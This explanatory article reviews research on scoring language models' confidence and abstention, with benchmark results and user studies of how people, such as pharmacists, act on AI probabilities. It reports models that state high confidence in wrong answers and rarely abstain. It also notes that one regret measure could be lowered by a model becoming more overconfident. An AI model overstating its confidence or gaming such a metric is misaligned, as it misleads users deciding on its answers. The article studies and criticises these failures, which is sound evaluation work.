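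One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields and also reports a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration error doesn't measure false answers. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly and states 0% confidence has the worst possible error. The first model would do no harm if software withheld its low-confidence answers, but it could mislead users who see the answers and ignore the stated confidence.

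Some developers have begun to penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (its report of test results) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This sets λ at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The net score is an improvement on accuracy, but it penalises errors far too little for a pharmacist. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but did not put numbers on the differences.

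Newer models can be very accurate and still give false answers often. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, at 57%. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to the 43% of questions it did not get right, about 38% of its replies were wrong. Its score would then fall below zero at a penalty of about 1.5 per wrong answer.

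### Stating the penalty in the question

If an evaluator penalizes wrong answers without announcing the penalty, the score depends on whether the model's willingness to guess happens to suit that penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which put the scoring rule in the question. A prompt might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The same model can then adjust how readily it guesses according to how harmful a wrong answer would be.

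They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | With safeguard | Score at λ = 1, penalty stated | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
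| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who judges it by accuracy would reject it. But it raises every score when the penalty is stated. For Gemini 3 Pro without a rubric, it removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5.

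Announcing the penalty also helped without the safeguard. At λ = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The models still abstained too little, and all four without the safeguard scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test without a stated penalty can also show whether a model treats a question about a drug dose as more important than a trivia question without being told to. Open rubrics don't test this ability because they state the penalty.

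### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Testing a model at several penalties produces several scores. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score to combine them. The model gives an answer and a confidence s, which are judged for imagined users with every threshold t from 0 to 1. A user with threshold t accepts the answer if s is at least t, then gains 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. This is the earlier rule with λ = t/(1 − t).

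Only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer, so adding up their results gives

$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) \ \text{ if wrong}.$$

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average of the scores for all questions. A right answer scores at most 1. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.4 at 90%, −3.6 at 99% and −5.9 at 99.9%. A single wrong answer at 100% would make the average negative infinity, so evaluators have to cap confidence just below 100%. The choice of cap can greatly affect the BAS of models whose confidence is often near 100%.

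The score is proper. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence s gives an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s equals p, so a model maximizes its expected score by reporting its confidence honestly.

BAS, the Brier score and log loss all average over users' decisions, though Wu and colleagues present only BAS as derived from decisions. The scores differ in how they weight users. BAS counts a right answer as worth 1 to every user, so a wrong answer does more damage to users with higher thresholds. On the scale where L is the same for everyone, this gives each threshold a weight of 1/(1 − t), or 1/α. Of the weight each score puts on ratios α from 0.01 to 0.99, the share between 0.01 and 0.05 is about 35% for BAS, 18% for log loss and 4% for the Brier score, so BAS suits cautious users better.

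For example, suppose each medication system always answers "this order is safe", with confidence equal to one minus its stated probability of harm.

| | System A | System B | System B recalibrated | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

After recalibration, System B draws level with System C, although its Brier score is still clearly worse.

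### Similar calibration, different harm

Wu and colleagues computed BAS for twelve models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions (MedQA) and problems from a mathematics competition (AIME). All twelve scored above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. On AIME, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the problems right and scored −5.06. Mistral's small model got 5% right but scored higher, at −1.68, because it was less confident in its errors.

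Two models with nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA show what the usual measures can miss. The table includes the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Area under risk–coverage curve | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Both models were badly overconfident, but Llama gave more of its wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to that answer's calibration gap, but more than doubles its BAS penalty. A cautious user who looked only at the usual measures would have no reason to prefer either model.

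Wu and colleagues then recalibrated Llama's confidence with isotonic regression. Its ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, but its BAS rose only to 0.024. Never answering would score 0, and stating a confidence of 19.4% for every answer would score 0.020, so the recalibrated model is close to System A. Recalibration stopped it from harming users, but its confidence carried too little information to help them much. Its area under the risk–coverage curve also suggests this, since it was 0.75, not far from the 0.81 or so that a random ordering of its answers would have given.

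Changing how the evaluator asks for confidence can also reduce the harm. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 without recalibration. GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.86 to −0.42. All five models in this comparison improved but stayed below zero, and their ability to rank their answers hardly changed.

Many of the twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models would score. In this sample, BAS correlated strongly with log loss, because the models' overconfident errors dominate both scores. An evaluator who already reports log loss may learn little more from BAS until models become less overconfident.

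### Whether models act on their own confidence

BAS assumes that someone applies a threshold to the stated confidence, but in ordinary use the model itself often decides whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RiskEval to test whether models make this decision in line with the confidence they state. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, varied it up to 100, and allowed them to abstain. The questions came from HLE, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

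The models hardly abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. At a penalty of 100, even a model that is 99% sure should abstain, but the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

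Wang and colleagues then used a rule, instead of the models' own choices, to decide whether to answer or abstain. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). The table shows some of the results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and adjusted for penalty size.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with model's own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
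|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule cut the losses of all ten models tested, but each still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence rarely reached the threshold of 91% or more, so the rule made it abstain on most questions. The rule helps less when a model assigns high confidence to wrong answers, as Qwen3-Next often did.

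RiskEval's regret measure can mislead because it relies on the confidence a model states, without checking whether that confidence is accurate. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models, 0.025, although fewer than half of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. A mismatch adds little regret when the stated confidence is close to the threshold for answering, and Qwen3-Next's average stated confidence of 94% was close to thresholds of 91% to 99%. A model that answers too often can therefore lower its regret by becoming more overconfident.

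Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave SimpleQA questions four answer options and measured each model's confidence when it had to choose one. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

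To test whether confidence causes changes in abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it processed the questions. They used examples where the model was more or less confident to calculate a direction in its activity that corresponds to confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activity towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting between the abstention option and the real answers. This is strong evidence that an internal confidence signal affects whether this model abstains.

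In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and raised T from 0 to 100. The models abstained more often as T rose, but did not follow the instruction exactly. GPT-4o was more cautious than the instruction required. When it was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a T of about 46.

### Why the two studies disagree

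Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the gap. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The results from Kalai and colleagues fit this explanation, since their models abstained more when the prompt stated how much credit abstaining would earn. However, they report similar results from a small trial with penalties, so working out the threshold may not be the only obstacle. Testing the same models on the same questions with both kinds of prompt would help settle this.

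The results also depended on the prompt's wording and the choice of models. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, even at high thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. These choices are reasonable for studying how abstention works, but they don't show how often models abstain when they should. A developer needs to test the exact prompt the product will use.

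Multiple-choice questions may also make abstention easier. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, the model could abstain by choosing option 5, just as it would choose any other answer. HLE's questions are also much harder, so an overconfident model has more chances to answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

Finally, abstentions can depend on confidence without being useful. When GPT-4o had to answer, it was right on 63.7% of the questions. When it could abstain, it was right on 30.0%, wrong on 13.4% and abstained on the rest. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. The difference between these rates is the peak of the value curve, so V was at most about 0.10, compared with 0.67 for System B. GPT-4o's abstentions helped only users with a penalty between about 1.5 and 2.2. At lower penalties it would have been better to answer everything,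 and at higher ones to answer nothing.

### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers

If models respond poorly to penalties, developers can train them to respond better or let separate software decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They scored a right answer at 1 − t, a wrong one at −t and an abstention at 0, which is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − t. They tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which they had not used to train the model's own decisions.

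The paper tested four variants of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. It also tested filters that leave the model unchanged and show only the answers whose estimated probability of being right exceeds the threshold. One filter used the probability that the original model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. For another, the learned selector, Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to recognise right answers. The main test used trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

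| Method | Score on TriviaQA | Share answered | Errors among answers | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model decides | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Filter, raw confidence | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Filter, recalibrated confidence | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector, recalibrated | 0.043 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
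| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration alone turned a harmful filter into a useful one without changing how the answers were ranked. The learned selector did better by improving the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the original confidence. It let more answers through with fewer errors.

The comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive because the results varied between training runs. The trained models responded weakly to the stated threshold. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions that the best variant answered fell by only about two percentage points, which resembles the pattern in RiskEval.

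Terven and colleagues identify a difficulty with their training method, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison cancels the change. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalized only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. This might explain some of the model's weak response to the threshold, although the paper did not establish the cause.

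On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, every method scored worse than abstaining on every question. The selector still ranked answers better than the original confidence did, but its probabilities had been calibrated on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, where at most 15% of the answers should have been wrong, 34% were. Strict grading overstated the number of errors. After a partial human review, the selector's average score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether it helps or harms.

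### Questions with different costs of error

The tests so far apply one penalty to every question in a run, though a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for each of its 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer and come from 17 existing datasets. The model should refuse the other half, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

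A right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer to question i loses L_i points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses C_R, which Lei and colleagues set at 2 to reflect the cost of seeking help elsewhere. For a question known to have an answer, the model should answer when

$$p \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1+L_i}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 20, the confidence threshold for answering is 18/21, or 86%. With no penalty for abstaining, it would be 95%. Penalizing needless refusals therefore makes guessing more attractive, and if the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, the model should always answer.

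To calculate their overall score, UtilityAUC, Lei and colleagues rank a model's responses by confidence, keep the top share and replace the rest with abstentions. They average the result over all possible shares and rescale it so that the worst possible system scores 0 and the best scores 1. The benchmark covers newer models than the other studies. The table shows some of the results for models run without extended reasoning and prompted with a reminder that they may refuse.

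| Model | Right, when an answer exists | Refused, when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, because it also answered many more questions that it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of the 20 models despite its modest accuracy.

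Extended reasoning did not reliably improve scores either. It made all four models tested more accurate on questions with answers but less likely to refuse questions without them. MiMo V2.5's score fell from 0.748 to 0.691, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.699 to about 0.73.

The penalties for mistakes are the weakest part of the benchmark. AI judges looked at four questions at a time and picked those where a mistake would have the most and least serious consequences. Lei and colleagues combined these choices into a ranking and converted it into penalties. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the AI ranking. That supports the order of the questions, but it can't show whether one mistake is ten times as bad as another, and the thresholds depend on such ratios.

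The main results also use a yes-or-no signal instead of graded confidence. Every answer gets a 1 and every refusal gets a 0, so the ranking cannot separate a model's surest answers from its guesses. On a sample of 3,000 questions, using self-reported confidence instead raised the scores of the five models tested by 0.03 to 0.065. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only 0.005, so a graded signal could easily reverse their order.

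The ranking of models also depends on the mix of questions. Half of the benchmark's questions call for refusal, which favours cautious models, so GPT-5.6 Sol might be a better choice for an assistant that mostly receives answerable questions. The penalty for needless refusals, C_R, also affects the ranking. The ranking changed little for values of C_R between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upwards, where models that answer more often did relatively better. A developer choosing a model should therefore recompute the scores with the penalties and the mix of questions expected in use.

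## How to test whether people decide better

An evaluator can compute relative economic value, V, from a log of probabilities and outcomes without involving any pharmacists. The calculation assumes a user who knows their cost–loss ratio, α, and checks every order whose stated probability exceeds it. Real pharmacists may use some other threshold, or stop trusting the software after a run of false alarms. They may also have information about a patient that the software lacks. The value they get can therefore be lower than the computed value, and occasionally higher.

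Modest lapses in checking can eliminate the whole benefit. Suppose pharmacists check only 70% of the 200 orders that System B rates at 60%, and the orders they skip are as likely to be harmful as the rest. They make 140 checks and find 56 harmful orders instead of 80.

| α | Computed V | V with 70% of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

At an α of 0.05, a hospital with these pharmacists would do slightly better to ignore System B and check everything.

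### Three groups and an ideal user

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods for measuring the uncertainty of language models. Their developers presented all 40 as ways to help users decide, but studies with users were rare. Most papers reported calibration error, the Brier score or a similar measure on simple question sets. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two papers used, only six had a meaningful connection to a task someone might want an AI's help with. Devic and colleagues point out that a person who needs the answer to a niche trivia question is probably in a quiz, where they couldn't use a language model. None of the 22 benchmarks involved decisions that could do harm.

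They call for studies that test whether people who get AI advice with a measure of its uncertainty decide better than people who get the same advice without the measure, and better than people who have no AI. Without the advice-only group, an evaluator might credit the uncertainty measure with a benefit that came from the advice. Without the no-AI group, the evaluator could miss that both kinds of advice made decisions worse.

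The hospital could run such a test on past orders with known outcomes. It would assign pharmacists at random to see the order alone, the order with the software's verdict, or the order with the verdict and a probability. Each pharmacist would decide which orders to check, and the evaluator would add up α for every check and 1 for every harmful order missed. All three groups should see the same orders, but no pharmacist should see an order twice, because they might remember it.

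The losses show which group did best, but not whether anyone could have done better. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu, Jessica Hullman and colleagues add a comparison with an ideal user. They assume that each person forms their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The ideal user sees the case and both judgments, and follows whichever judgment is more likely to lead to a good result.

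Suppose a pharmacist and the software disagree about 100 orders, and on each order exactly one of the two is right. On 50 of these orders the software reports high confidence, and it is right 80% of the time. On the other 50 it reports low confidence, and it is right 30% of the time. Each right decision earns one point.

| Policy | Points |
|---|---|
| Always follow the pharmacist | 45 |
| Always follow the software | 55 |
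| Ideal user | 75 |
| Follow the software on the best 70 orders | 67 |
| Follow the software on 70 orders picked at random | 52 |

The better of the two fixed policies is the baseline, here 55 points, so combining the two judgments could add at most 20. A real pharmacist who follows the software on 70 orders picked more or less at random loses 23 points compared with the ideal user. If R is the ideal user's score, B the real person's, Rᵐ the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as that person does, and Δ the most that combining could add, then

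$$\frac{R-B}{\Delta} = \underbrace{\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta}}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}.$$

The reliance loss is 8/20 = 0.40 and comes from following the software too often. The discrimination loss is 15/20 = 0.75 and comes from following it on the wrong orders. Together they exceed 1, so the pharmacist did worse than the baseline.

Guo, Wu and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little by also considering people's judgments, so the experiment could not have shown much benefit from collaboration. An evaluator can check for this problem in a small pilot before paying for a full study.

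In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admissions test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. In the original paper, the researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than an ideal user would have, but following it on the wrong questions accounted for almost all of the gain they missed. Telling them to be more sceptical in general would not have helped much, because they needed to know which answers to doubt.

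In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants did better at stating a probability than at making a yes-or-no prediction, and no fixed rule connected their probabilities to their yes-or-no predictions. An evaluator who only asks people how likely harm is will therefore not learn what they would do about it.

The ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that fits the experiment's outcomes too closely gives the ideal user knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo, Wu and colleagues also computed a cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

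### Salting roads with and without probabilities

Psychologists have tested the cost–loss rule on people using weather forecasts. In the dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked 304 students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads untreated cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. These costs give an α of one sixth, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

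All four groups saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth also saw advice from a decision aid that applied the 17% threshold. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $6,000 times the chance of freezing for not salting, so luck did not affect the score.

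The table gives the results for about 150 people who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The costs in the last column follow from LeClerc's figures.

| What people saw | Excess over the best possible cost | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $1,013 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $1,015 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $1,051 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $1,064 |
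| *Ideal user of the probabilities* | $0 | $924 |
| *Salting every night* | $76 | $1,000 |

Seeing probabilities cut the excess cost by about a third, but all four groups would have spent less by salting every night. With an average freezing probability of about 25%, V was roughly 0.10 for an ideal user of these forecasts but −0.02 for the people who saw the percentages.

Part of this shortfall may come from the way LeClerc paid people. They received cash only for the money they had left beyond what they would have had by salting every night. Always salting therefore earned nothing, which gave people a good reason to gamble. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the forecast formats than about how a real road manager would perform.

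When LeClerc asked 226 participants about their strategy, only two described anything like comparing the cost with the penalty, as the cost–loss rule requires. The few participants who named a threshold averaged 31% in the percentage group and 27% in the frequency group, well above the rule's 17%. A hospital that shows pharmacists a probability should probably tell them what threshold to compare it with.

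When people began with the less accurate forecasts, the benefit of seeing probabilities disappeared and didn't return when the forecasts improved. A test with only one order of events or only a few cases could miss this.

### False alarms and the willingness to act

The decision aid gave the best possible advice, yet it did not significantly improve decisions compared with the temperature alone. False alarms may be part of the reason. When α is low, a good system recommends precautions that usually turn out unnecessary. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with another version of the salting game. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, adding nine false alarms, so that 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt were unnecessary, made people moderately less likely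 to follow the advice. That share of false alarms, 68%, is close to System B's, since 120 of the 200 orders it puts at 60% are harmless.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with recommendations more directly. In their game, 240 students played 100 rounds and earned money based on their results. In each round they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied between rounds but averaged 50%. Protection cost 75 tokens for half the students, so any of them who knew only the average chance should have taken the risk every time. The table shows how often these students chose the better action.

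| Information each round | When taking the risk was better | When paying was better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

The last column matters most for value. People who know the base rate already take the risk, so a forecast can save them money only by persuading them to pay when the danger is unusually high. Probabilities did this much better than recommendations alone. When protection cost 25 tokens, the sensible default was to pay, and probabilities were again better than recommendations alone, this time at persuading people to take a risk.

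As false alarms accumulated, students became less willing to depart from their default, especially those who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that a bare recommendation sounds certain and so loses more credibility when it is wrong. In a second study, with 118 students, they explained how the recommendations were calculated, but this did not make up for leaving out the probability. If a hospital replaces System B's percentages with a plain red flag to keep the screen simple, pharmacists might therefore check fewer of the flagged orders.

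### What readers learn from a language model's answer

A language model usually conveys its uncertainty through the wording of its answer, if at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of the model's own uncertainty reaches readers. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for readers' estimates was only about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

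These are older models, but their internal scores fall within the 0.70 to 0.85 range that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* found in its survey. A newer model with a better signal could still fail to pass it on.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. They analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that readers' judgments of the model's answers became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

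Participants in an experiment should be able to take precautions, just as a pharmacist can check a doubtful order. Without that option, the experiment will underestimate the value of uncertainty information, because in the cost–loss model all of that value comes from taking precautions in the right cases. The share of wrong answers should also be realistic. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions with a wide spread of model confidence, so the models were right on only about half of the multiple-choice questions. This suits a study of how people respond to confidence, but a hospital where 10% of orders are harmful couldn't use the results to estimate its own savings.

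In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people decided eight questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could follow its links or search the web before deciding. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one for individual words, separate parts of the reasoning or the whole response. The researchers also asked which checks, if any, had informed each decision. An evaluator comparing these displays has to consider the number of checks together with the errors that remain, because less checking is an improvement if the unchecked answers are right but a danger if they are wrong.

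The largest of these experiments measured people's ratings, not their decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, or wording that sounded more or less sure. People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

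The type of indicator slightly affected people's trust at first, but the effect vanished once they knew whether the answer was right. This is roughly what one would expect of sensible users, who no longer need an indicator once they know the truth. Indicators could still be useful before then, when people have to decide.

The experiment by Warren and colleagues could not have shown a benefit, because it assigned high and low confidence equally often to right and wrong answers. In one version, a false answer that recommended five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug could appear with either level of confidence. Such an indicator has no resolution, so its V is at best 0. People still rated high-confidence answers as more accurate, 3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale, a gap about as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers. Readers apparently give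 some weight to a confidence label whether or not it contains any information.

Another obstacle is that users may misinterpret a percentage. In the same paper's interviews with eight chatbot users, some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so nobody else needed to. Users can compare a percentage with α only if they interpret it as the chance that the answer is right.

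### When calibrated confidence conflicts with the user's own

Even a user who interprets the percentage correctly may be unable to make the best decisions with it if they also have knowledge of their own. Suppose a hospital's screening software uses only the dose. It gives ordinary doses a 5% probability of harm and unusually low doses 30%, and both figures are calibrated. The pharmacist also knows which patients have failing kidneys and worries more about them. These patients need low doses, so an ordinary dose is dangerous for them.

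| Patient | Software's figure | Orders | Harmful | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 5% | 750 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Healthy kidneys | 30% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Failing kidneys | 5% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Failing kidneys | 30% | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The pharmacist is right to worry, since 21% of the orders for patients with failing kidneys are harmful, compared with 8% of the others. When α is 0.10, the best policy is to check the orders in the two middle rows, which gives a V of 0.81. But the pharmacist would then have to check a worrying order when the software shows 5% and release an equally worrying one when it shows 30%. Someone who treats a higher figure as a reason for more caution will never do that. Their best policy is to check the orders in the last three rows, which gives a V of 0.72.

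Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, but nobody who responds to both in the natural direction can decide optimally. This happens because the AI's confidence is calibrated on average across the person's levels of confidence, not within each level. The theorem proves only that calibrated models can be suboptimal when people combine the AI's predictions with their own, although Devic and colleagues report it as proof that they "always" will be.

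The remedy is a form of multicalibration, in which the developer recalibrates separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the pharmacist would enter how worried they were, and the software would then show the rates in the last column. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that users can then decide optimally, or nearly so, while still treating higher confidence as a reason for more trust.

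*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated for the three main groups, but its confidence matched the players' own confidence better in some groups than in others. When players' first guesses were poor, those in the better-matched groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

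That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the match, because the researchers varied the match by biasing which cards people saw, so the groups also had different evidence. A fourth group provides a better test, because it saw the same kind of cards as the worst-matched group but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to suit the players. The improvement was only about two percentage points. The theorem identifies a real problem, but this experiment gives little reason to think that correcting it will usually bring large gains.

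Other evidence also suggests that the best-calibrated display is not always the best one for people. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which people decided better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) studied learning instead. Novices practised with predictions from a single AI that was about 94% accurate. The researchers displayed its probabilities in three ways, then tested the novices without the AI. The display that best matched the AI's accuracy did not teach people the best calibration. A training hospital might therefore want different figures for teaching pharmacists than for screening live orders.

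### Which systems need a user study

User studies are slow and expensive, and their results may not carry over to a new screen layout, let alone another hospital. Devic and colleagues reply that a bad deployment is worse. Their example is software from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed poorly in use, and clinicians came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. This is a good argument for testing high-stakes systems, but not for running a user study on every new method or software update.

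Computed value is enough when the probability triggers the action automatically. If a hospital's software releases every order with a probability below a fixed threshold and sends the rest to a pharmacist who must check them, nobody's trust or interpretation affects the result. The same applies to a filter that withholds a language model's doubtful answers.

Computed value can also rule out a system with little work. Schneider and colleagues estimate that reporting it for a few kinds of decision adds only a few columns to a table of results. If a system's uncertainty would be worthless even to an ideal user with no other information, as System A's is, a study of how to display it would waste money.

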